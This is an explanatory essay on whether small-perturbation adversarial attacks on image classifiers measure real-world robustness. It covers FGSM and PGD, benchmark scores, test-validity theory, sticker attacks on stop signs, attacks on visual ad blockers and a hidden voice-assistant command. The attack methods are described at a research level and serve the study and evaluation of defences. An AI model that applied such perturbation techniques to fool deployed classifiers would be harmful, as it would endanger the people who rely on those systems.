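# Do small-perturbation attacks measure robustness to real adversaries?

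## Small perturbations, attacks and what it means for a test to be valid

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a model that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it "ostrich". A model is robust to the extent that it resists such inputs. For most of the past decade, researchers have measured robustness by running an attack program that makes small, bounded changes to test images and counting the images the model still gets right. Many people take that count as a measure of how well the model would hold up against a person who wants it to fail, but this interpretation is disputed.

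Researchers were already studying attacks on spam filters and malware detectors when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to ignore tiny changes to a picture, since such changes do not turn one object into another. But for many images, they could compute a tiny change that made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, misclassify the image as an ostrich. The typical change was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Random noise was much less effective than computed changes. Heavy random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, yet a network still classified half of them correctly. Computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

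Szegedy and colleagues used "adversarial example" to mean a slightly altered copy of an ordinary input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broader sense of any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake. They argue that rules limiting attackers to small changes match few real security problems.

### The changes an attacker may make

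A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, L(x, y), which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label y. An attacker changes the input to raise the loss, without changing the weights.

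Write δ for the change, so that the model receives x + δ. The attacker needs some limit, because otherwise they could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. The usual limit is a norm, which expresses the size of δ as a single number. Three norms are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one of the numbers.
- L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
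- L0 is a count of how many numbers have changed, by whatever amount.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the rules allow, and the norm ball around x is the set of inputs within ε of x.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers with defences, uses typical budgets. On CIFAR-10 it allows an L∞ change of 8/255 or an L2 change of 0.5, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, an L∞ change of 4/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ change of 8/255 means that each value can move up or down by at most eight levels. These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same.

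A good score under the L∞ limit does not guarantee a good score under the L2 limit, or the reverse, because each limit allows changes that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, the L∞ limit, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who changes only one number can move it by 0.5 under the L2 limit, which is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

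With these pieces in place the standard objective fits on a line:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this maximisation inside a second problem, which is to choose the weights that minimise the average of those worst-case losses. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer one is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. They used the L∞ ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and described finding better stand-ins as an important task for later work.

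The 2013 experiments had used a different formulation, now known as a minimum-norm attack. There the attacker fixes the outcome, a wrong label, and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving x + δ a wrong label.

The result for each image is a distance, whereas the fixed-budget attack gives only success or failure. Suppose the smallest successful changes for three images are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in the L∞ norm. At a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), the model withstands the best possible attack on two of the three images. At 8/255 (about 0.031), it withstands the attack on only one. Every image's minimum distance together determines the model's score at any budget, whereas a test at one budget gives only the score at that budget.

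### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and the score for some picture is +2, so the model outputs "cat".

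Now the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255, or about 0.031, and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0031, but the thousand changes add up to 0.031 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3.1. The score falls from +2 to −1.1, and the model's output changes to "dog". In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

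Random noise has a much smaller effect, because most of the changes cancel when each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The score typically moves by about 0.1, so a shift of 2 would be twenty standard deviations from the mean.

In the same example, whether the classifier passes depends on how the test limits the perturbation. The smallest L∞ change that brings the score down to zero is 2/100 = 0.02, about five brightness levels, so the classifier fails at a budget of 8/255. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the best attack lowers the score by only about 1.6, and the classifier still answers "cat". Under an L0 limit, the attacker would have to change more than twenty inputs, even if each could vary over its whole range.

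Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for much the same reason, because they are built from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Later evidence counts against the strict form of that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked copy lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more often along the path between them than along a random path. The arithmetic shows how a thousand tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks err.

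### How an attack searches

In the linear example the attacker could read the right direction for each change off the weights. For a network, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives, for each input number, how steeply the loss rises as that number rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient once and moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

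x + ε · sign(∇L).

On a linear classifier, this is the same attack as in the worked example, and no other change within the L∞ budget does more damage. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or above.

A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that was right at the start of a long step may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps. It starts from a random point in the norm ball, computes the gradient, takes a small step that raises the loss, and repeats. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ ball, that means trimming each number to within ε of its original value. After a set number of steps, the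 researcher can restart from another random point and keep the worst result. A typical recent evaluation, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), uses 20 or 100 steps, each of size ε/10.

For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This matters because a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, and some defences obstruct the search without removing the model's errors.

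FGSM and PGD both require white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model and its weights and so can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. They can still build adversarial examples on their own model and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many examples built on one network also fool another, even when the two were trained on separate sets of images.

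White-box access is the most commonly studied setting, according to *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), and for good reason. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defender cannot reasonably count on keeping the design secret, and that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, though the reverse does not hold.

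A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants (any wrong label, or one in particular) and what the attacker can do, which in these tests means the norm and the budget. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. They point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### From attack to score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. The allowed changes include leaving the input as it is, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images.

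Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network in reasonable time. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but attacks can miss errors, so the reported number is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that certain images are safe. Croce and colleagues describe this bound as often far below the true value.

To make the upper bound as tight as they can at reasonable cost, they use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of two versions of PGD, a minimum-norm attack and a black-box attack. Each runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. The leaderboard that RobustBench keeps for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 gives an idea of the results:

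| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The field has made a lot of progress by its own measure. The second-place model shows why the reported figures are upper bounds. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the highest on the list, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10%.

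Robust accuracy is an average over images, so, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images easiest to attack. The usual pair of numbers also doesn't show how much the defence lowered clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from the leaderboards with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture. On average, the robust models had lower clean accuracy, by 4 points in the mildest setting and 14 in the worst.

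### What it takes for a test to be valid

All of this makes robust accuracy precise, but it does not settle what robust accuracy measures. The most developed vocabulary for that question comes from psychology, where testers have long tried to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "construct" for a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that is supposed to show in a person's test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. They illustrated this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation can be reported without interpretation, but a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be defended against other explanations, such as that X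 measures academic ambition. The anxiety explanation gains support if X also correlates with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale. The ambition explanation loses support if X is almost unrelated to career goals.

The same analysis applies to robust accuracy. A model's score of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 is a fact, but the claim that the model is hard for an attacker to fool is about a construct and needs evidence from outside the test. The psychologist Samuel Messick built a general theory on this difference in 1989. Restating it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The same 73.71% can therefore be sound evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. Validity is also "a matter of degree, not all or none", as Messick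 wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990).

Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for example, applies them to tests of language models, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 benchmarks. Three kinds of evidence are most relevant to robustness tests.

Content validity concerns whether the items in a test represent the whole concept or, in the words of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), "only an easily measurable subset". An L∞ test at 8/255 includes no rotated photographs, though an attacker may well be able to rotate one.

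Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same concept. If the models that best resist small pixel changes also best resist rotations and colour shifts, the agreement counts in favour of both tests. PGD and AutoAttack within one norm ball are too alike for this purpose, so similar scores from them mostly show that the search is dependable, which psychologists would call reliability. If two tests fail to correlate, Cronbach and Meehl observed, either test or the construct itself may be at fault, and in this case "robustness" may not be a single property. Discriminant validity requires that a score not vary with things unrelated to the concept. Robust accuracy fails this requirement when a defence raises it merely by hiding the gradient from the attack.

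A test has predictive validity if its results predict the outcome the tester ultimately cares about. For example, a bank could check whether fraud detectors with higher robust accuracy led to smaller fraud losses over the following year.

A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but may still give them a block test because the score predicts something about their work. A small-perturbation test might be useful in the same way. Few attackers may ever bother to change pixel values by eight levels, but the models that withstand such changes might also be the ones that withstand everything else. A test also need not resemble what it measures. The length of a column of mercury doesn't look like warmth, but people came to trust the thermometer because its readings agreed with the sense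 of touch and then proved more regular than touch. That trust, however, rested on evidence gathered over time and from outside the instrument. Which of these kinds of validity, if any, does a small-perturbation score have?

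## The case that small-perturbation tests measure the wrong threat

The best-known argument that small-perturbation scores have little validity for security comes from Gilmer and colleagues. In 2018 they examined papers that proposed defences against small perturbations for security reasons. Well over fifty used much the same rules, in which the attacker starts from an input drawn at random from the data and must keep the perturbation within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers are bound by those rules. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should be able to name at least one real system that the rules fit. In test-theory terms, they were questioning content validity, because the test contains only one kind of attack, and perhaps not one that any attacker needs.

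### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are allowed to submit. Under the strictest rule, *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker gets a random input and may make only changes that a person could not detect when comparing the two versions. The norm ball roughly approximates this rule.

In a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also starts with a given input but can make any change that leaves the content intact. Suppose a pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border round it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes but won't mind, because they want to see the fight. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass the person in them is similarly free to alter the pictures, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

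An attacker who needs only a *non-suspicious input* can build it from scratch, as long as a person would take it for something ordinary. One example is a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example assumes somebody is in the room to hear the advertisement, since otherwise the command would not need to be hidden. It also assumes that the device obeys without announcing what it is doing. They also describe a group of banned people who want to get any one of their members past face-recognition cameras while guards watch for masks. The group can use any disguise that looks like a real face.

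With a *content-constrained input*, the attacker can submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that runs and does the damage. Neither has a reason to lightly edit a random piece of old spam or malware. An *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold whatever they like in front of the camera.

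Gilmer and colleagues found a plausible example for every category except indistinguishable perturbation. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it may give them deniability or more time before anyone notices. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one, or start from a different input.

That last option helps the attacker considerably. In the standard test, the evaluator picks the image and the attacker must make the model fail on it. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular message is in roughly this position, but a spammer who will settle for any advertisement can write many and send whichever gets through. The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.71%. If an attacker can choose among ten randomly drawn images, the chance that a model with that accuracy withstands the attack on all ten is 0.7371¹⁰, or about 5%.

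Whether the attacker or the defender goes first also affects who wins. If the attacker first commits to a method that does not depend on the model, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and look for remaining errors. In standard tests, the defender goes first and never gets to respond. Spam filtering, by contrast, is a repeated game, so a filter that stops this month's trick is useful even if spammers get round it next month. A fixed model also repeats its errors, so an attacker can exploit the same error many times. *A Research Agenda* (2019) suggests models that change each time they run as a possible solution.

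### The stop sign

Researchers most often used an altered stop sign to show that adversarial examples are dangerous. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a classifier classify it as "Speed Limit 45".

The sticker attack took a lot of work. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had white-box access to it. They photographed road signs at various distances and angles and in different light, then computed a perturbation covering the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it where the classifier was weakest. They then confined the perturbation to sticker-shaped patches in those places and recomputed it, looking for one pattern that would work across all the photographs and penalising colours that a printer could not reproduce. The printed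 stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

The stickers are plainly visible. Eykholt and colleagues designed them to look like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attack follows the small-perturbation rules only if "small" means that few pixels change. They also ask why anyone who wanted driverless cars to miss a stop sign would bother making such stickers. Knocking the sign over takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or, as *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) suggests, hang a fake branch in front of it.

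Attacks on traffic signs were less reliable in later tests on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, including an extension of the 2017 sticker method. They computed the stickers on public models and tried them on four recent cars from best-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, one of which used the sticker method, succeeded every time against the same car's stop-sign detector. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

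Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the difference. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they had passed its position. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore have to work throughout the approach, whereas a sign removed before the car arrives never enters its memory.

Stop signs do come down, and people have died as a result. In 1996 a truck killed three teenagers at a Florida junction where the stop sign was lying by the road. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing the sign, but an appeal court reversed the convictions. One witness had seen a truck backing towards the sign the day before, and others said it had been down for days. Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) puts the cost of repairing and replacing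 vandalised signs in the United States at more than $50 million a year.

The comparison omits some advantages that stickers may offer an attacker. A fallen sign endangers every driver, and anyone passing can report it, whereas stickers that look like graffiti could affect only machines and might stay up for longer. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that driverless cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind. If they do cope, an attacker who wants to cause a crash needs some method other than knocking a sign over. A stop sign that the car reads as a speed limit gives it false information, which may be harder to handle than no information. So the stop sign example better supports making cars safe when signs are missing before worrying about stickers than it supports the claim that subtle attacks will never matter.

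People who want to disrupt driverless cars have found easy ways to do it. In 2023 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that activists had immobilised dozens of robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The activists said in a video that "anyone can do it" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who was trapping Waymo cars with cones in November 2026.

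### The argument, premise by premise

Without its examples, the argument runs as follows:

1. A security test should give its attacker the options that real attackers have.
2. Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes too small to notice.
3. An attacker with several options takes the cheapest one that works, and this usually lies outside the norm ball.
4. A model that withstands attacks inside the ball may still fail against attacks outside it.

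Therefore, robust accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model would resist a real attacker.

Almost everyone agrees that a security test should be realistic, but the test still needs limits on what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends limits on perturbations partly by arguing that an attacker without limits can usually get past any defence. Gilmer and colleagues agree that good rules give both attacker and defender a chance, but they want the limits to come from the attacker's situation, such as a spammer's need to deliver an advertisement.

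The standard rules can also favour the attacker unrealistically by providing the model's weights and allowing unlimited attempts. Kevin Eykholt, lead author of the sticker paper, later took up this complaint with Ahmed and colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024). They examined a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a nurse or doctor could see the model and about 30% of a week's access log, which is nearly 25,000 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week.

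They also tested defenders who monitor queries. A PGD attacker who kept trying until something worked needed about seven rounds against an adversarially trained image classifier. When a monitor looked for suspiciously similar queries, the attacker succeeded only 6 to 13 times out of 100, depending on the monitor. An attacker who spaced the queries out with enough harmless ones could still succeed almost every time, but needed many more queries. Monitoring also does nothing against someone who prepares the attack on a private copy of the model. Still, the result shows that a defender can have useful options that robust accuracy does not measure.

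Ad blocking is a serious counterexample to the claim that attackers seldom need invisible changes. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by sight. Replying directly to Gilmer and colleagues, they called the standard threat model "entirely appropriate" for this case. The ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an advertising network can download it and inspect the model. The network has to show a particular advertisement and cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through, and the user should not notice anything odd. Their perturbed images and page elements misled seven visual ad detectors with success rates of 100%. In a talk urging researchers to attack real systems, Carlini (2021) also said that ad blocking has a realistic threat model, but noted that norm limits do not matter for malware.

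Two more recent papers describe other possible cases where an attacker needs small perturbations. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker alters harmless pictures and spreads them online. When people include one in a request to an AI system, a safety filter mistakes it for dangerous content and blocks the request. On this account, the changes have to be invisible so that people keep sharing the pictures. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) had six US election security experts vote on how much noise would go unnoticed, and arrived at an L∞ budget of 16/255.

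These cases weaken the claim that nobody needs subtlety. They do less for strict indistinguishability, because the person looking at the altered advertisement or the shared picture normally has no original to compare it with. A change that looks like ordinary compression or a slightly odd background might pass. In the terms of the 2018 categories, most of these attackers need a non-suspicious input or a content-preserving change, and a norm ball includes only some of the inputs that would serve. (Norms are also a poor guide to what people can see.)

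Whether an attacker has an easier option than small perturbations depends on what the defender has already blocked. For example, Facebook evaded one popular ad blocker by scrambling the hidden page code behind the word "Sponsored". This trick fails against an ad blocker that analyzes the page as displayed, so an advertiser has reason to compute perturbations only against that kind of blocker. The economic argument therefore weakens as defenders block easier attacks.

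An attacker can defeat an image classifier by submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it is hard to prevent. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) similarly points out that attackers can exploit naturally occurring errors without using gradients. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the ordinarily trained model misclassifies about one clean image in 19, and the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about one in 8. The second model has far better robust accuracy, but an attacker submitting unaltered photographs would need fewer than half as many tries, on average, to find an error.

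Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others on this point and set out the disagreement in the same paper. For security, Goodfellow argued, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and carry them over to other models. FGSM finds an error in most undefended models with one computed step, however rare such errors are among all possible inputs. Goodfellow preferred to ask how often an attacker would have to be present for a defence to be worth its cost. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the defence pays when

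p × (gain in robust accuracy) > (1 − p) × (loss in clean accuracy).

In the example the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. With the leaderboard figures, this threshold is about 15% for the model from Mądry and colleagues and only 1.5% for the highest-ranked entry. The 1.5% is probably too low, since an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture would probably have higher clean accuracy than the baseline used here. Even so, the objection that defences reduce clean accuracy too much has become weaker since 2018. But the calculation assumes that every attacker stays inside the norm ball, which is the point in dispute.

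The last premise, that robustness inside the ball may not extend beyond it, can be tested by experiment. Gilmer and colleagues ran a small test on the handwritten-digit model from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line across each image at a random angle, without using the model's weights. Half the time, this caused an error within six tries. This is one model on a simple task, and its designers had never claimed it would resist such changes. Still, the results show that a model can score very well under the standard rules and fail completely under rules that a real attacker would find more natural.

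### What they wanted researchers to do instead

Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from a real system and, if possible, from attacks that people have already made on it. They praise a spam filter designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, which spammers commonly used at the time, although the filter could still fail in the worst case. Authors should say where the attacker's starting input comes from, how many tries the attacker gets, and why any loss of clean accuracy is acceptable for the system.

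For content-preserving attacks, they proposed collecting families of changes that leave the content intact, such as rotations or added lines, and keeping some families out of training so that the defender faces changes it did not prepare for. They expected such tests to be more reliable than worst-case searches, which had repeatedly made weak defences look strong. Where an attacker has even more freedom, they doubted that any general test would work and advised solving particular problems one at a time. Sometimes the solution lies outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its appearance.

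They suggested that research on small perturbations continue, but as a contribution to machine learning, with no claim about security. Removing an error that an optimiser finds still improves the model. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) makes the same distinction from a more sympathetic position. It argues that adversarial examples deserve serious concern, but that most explanations of why they are worrying are "overly literal". In its view, the examples prove that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes.

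### What defence papers assume now

Recent papers suggest that many researchers have not changed their assumptions since the survey ended in 2018. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as the stability of a prediction under small input perturbations, and limits the attacker to a norm ball. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) calls the white-box version of these rules "established" and does not let the attacker alter an input in any other way.

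*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) comes closest to the pattern that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. It studies single perturbations that work on many images, and it justifies the work by citing threats to face recognition, self-driving cars, speech recognition and malware detection. But it confines the attacker to a norm ball, while noting that other definitions of closeness are possible. A malware author has no more reason to stay within that limit now than in 2018. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) cites concerns about healthcare and aviation, and it also uses L∞ attacks in its experiments. It does question another standard assumption, arguing that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their models' parameters.

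A handful of papers cannot show how common these assumptions are, and some researchers have moved in the direction Gilmer and colleagues wanted. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against L∞ attacks and tests them on two other norms and on common image corruptions, but acknowledges that a gap with the real world remains. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a method for having people judge attacks that have no norm limit, and found that an attack's success in fooling several models is a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) criticises norm balls for treating every direction of change alike and for using the same limit around every image, but still calls them "a natural starting point" for studying robustness.

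## The case for keeping small-perturbation tests

Researchers who defend small-perturbation tests mostly agree that real attackers aren't limited to small changes. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited", citing Gilmer and colleagues. They would keep the tests anyway, because they think a model that cannot withstand small changes will "almost certainly" fail against more realistic attackers, though a model that withstands small changes may fail too.

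### Why a failure says more than a pass

Let S be the test's allowed set for an image, and let S′ be a real attacker's allowed set. Suppose S′ contains all of S.

1. If the model classifies every input in S′ correctly, it also classifies every input in S correctly, because all of S lies inside S′.
2. Every image that counts as robust under S′ therefore counts as robust under S, so robust accuracy over S′ cannot be higher than robust accuracy over S.

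The highest-ranked model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An attacker who can make all the same changes and also rotate the picture therefore has a way to cause an error on at least 26.29% of the images. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the proof sets no lower limit on accuracy over S′. The share reached 100% for the handwritten-digit model when Gilmer and colleagues repainted the backgrounds. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes resistance to norm-bounded changes as a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for robustness.

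Researchers can't close the gap by raising ε until the ball includes the attacks they care about. The repainted digits were so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also contain pictures of other digits, which should get a different label.

The proof holds only if the real attacker can do everything the test allows, and some attackers cannot. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can change the pixels only through a printer, daylight and a camera, so a pattern that raises one pixel by eight levels and lowers the next may never reach the model. Similarly, a malware detector may represent a program as a list of features, and many small changes to that list correspond to no working program. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often implicitly assume that the attacker can set the model's input features directly.

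Other attackers can make the changes but may not know which ones to make, because they lack the model's weights or can query it only a few times. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a forbidden picture, which leaves the attacker one attempt per account. The inclusion argument still applies to the worst case, since the error exists and lies within the attacker's reach. But it doesn't show how often this attacker would find the error. Examples prepared on another model often fail on the real target, as the tests on commercial cars showed.

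The argument is therefore strongest in cases like the visual ad blocker, where the attacker has a copy of the model and controls the image file. It is weak for attackers who work through a camera or have only one guess.

### Claims that others can check

Carlini and colleagues want even defences with no security purpose to state a threat model, so that an experiment could contradict their claims. It is hard to refute the claim that a model "resists attackers", but the claim that it classifies 60% of a set of images correctly under every L∞ change of up to 8/255 can be refuted by finding changes within that limit that cause errors on more than 40% of the images.

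The norm ball also saves a lot of labelling. If small changes never alter the true label, every image in the ball has the same label as the original, and a program can test the model on new images without a person labelling them. Gilmer and colleagues recognise this advantage but point out that the balls cover only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs and that the rest is difficult to evaluate automatically.

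Researchers have refuted many such claims. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper by Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, gives a later count of more than 50. Gilmer and colleagues see this record as evidence against the tests, and they expect the cycle of claims and refutations to continue as long as robust accuracy remains the main measure. Supporters of the tests can reply that the refutations were possible only because the claims were exact. Both points seem partly right. Exact claims made the mistakes visible, but a reader who trusted a newly published score would often have been misled.

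Shared rules also let researchers compare many models at once. Bunzel could examine 186 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, because RobustBench had run the same attack on every model within each of four settings. Only two had higher clean accuracy than the ordinarily trained baseline for their architecture, each by about 0.4 points.

The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* offers a less flattering explanation for the popularity of these tests. It speculates that researchers like the problem because one short equation defines it and working on it takes no knowledge of any particular application. A precise definition makes a measurement easy to repeat, but it is not evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

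### What a certificate proves

We can sometimes prove that a model makes no errors within a norm ball. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each input number with the range of values the attacker can give it, then working out the range of every score. The linear classifier from earlier has 1,000 inputs and a score of +2 for "cat". An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move the score by at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, so the score stays between 1 and 3 and the answer stays "cat". With a budget of 8/255, the range runs from −1.1 to 5.1 and the proof fails. In a deep network, the computed ranges are usually too wide and become looser with every layer, so the method fails to certify many safe images.

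Another method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any model. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label's share of the copies is at least p and no other label's share exceeds q, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. Because p and q come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

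Proofs are still expensive in accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" while also keeping its interval bounds tight. They compared it with earlier methods, including SortNet, a network whose design limits how quickly its outputs can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of SortNet's general type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The results at that budget were:

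| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |

The student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can prove it. The teacher's certified accuracy is so low because the verification program could not prove any of the first ten images safe within a 1,000-second limit, not because anyone found errors on them.

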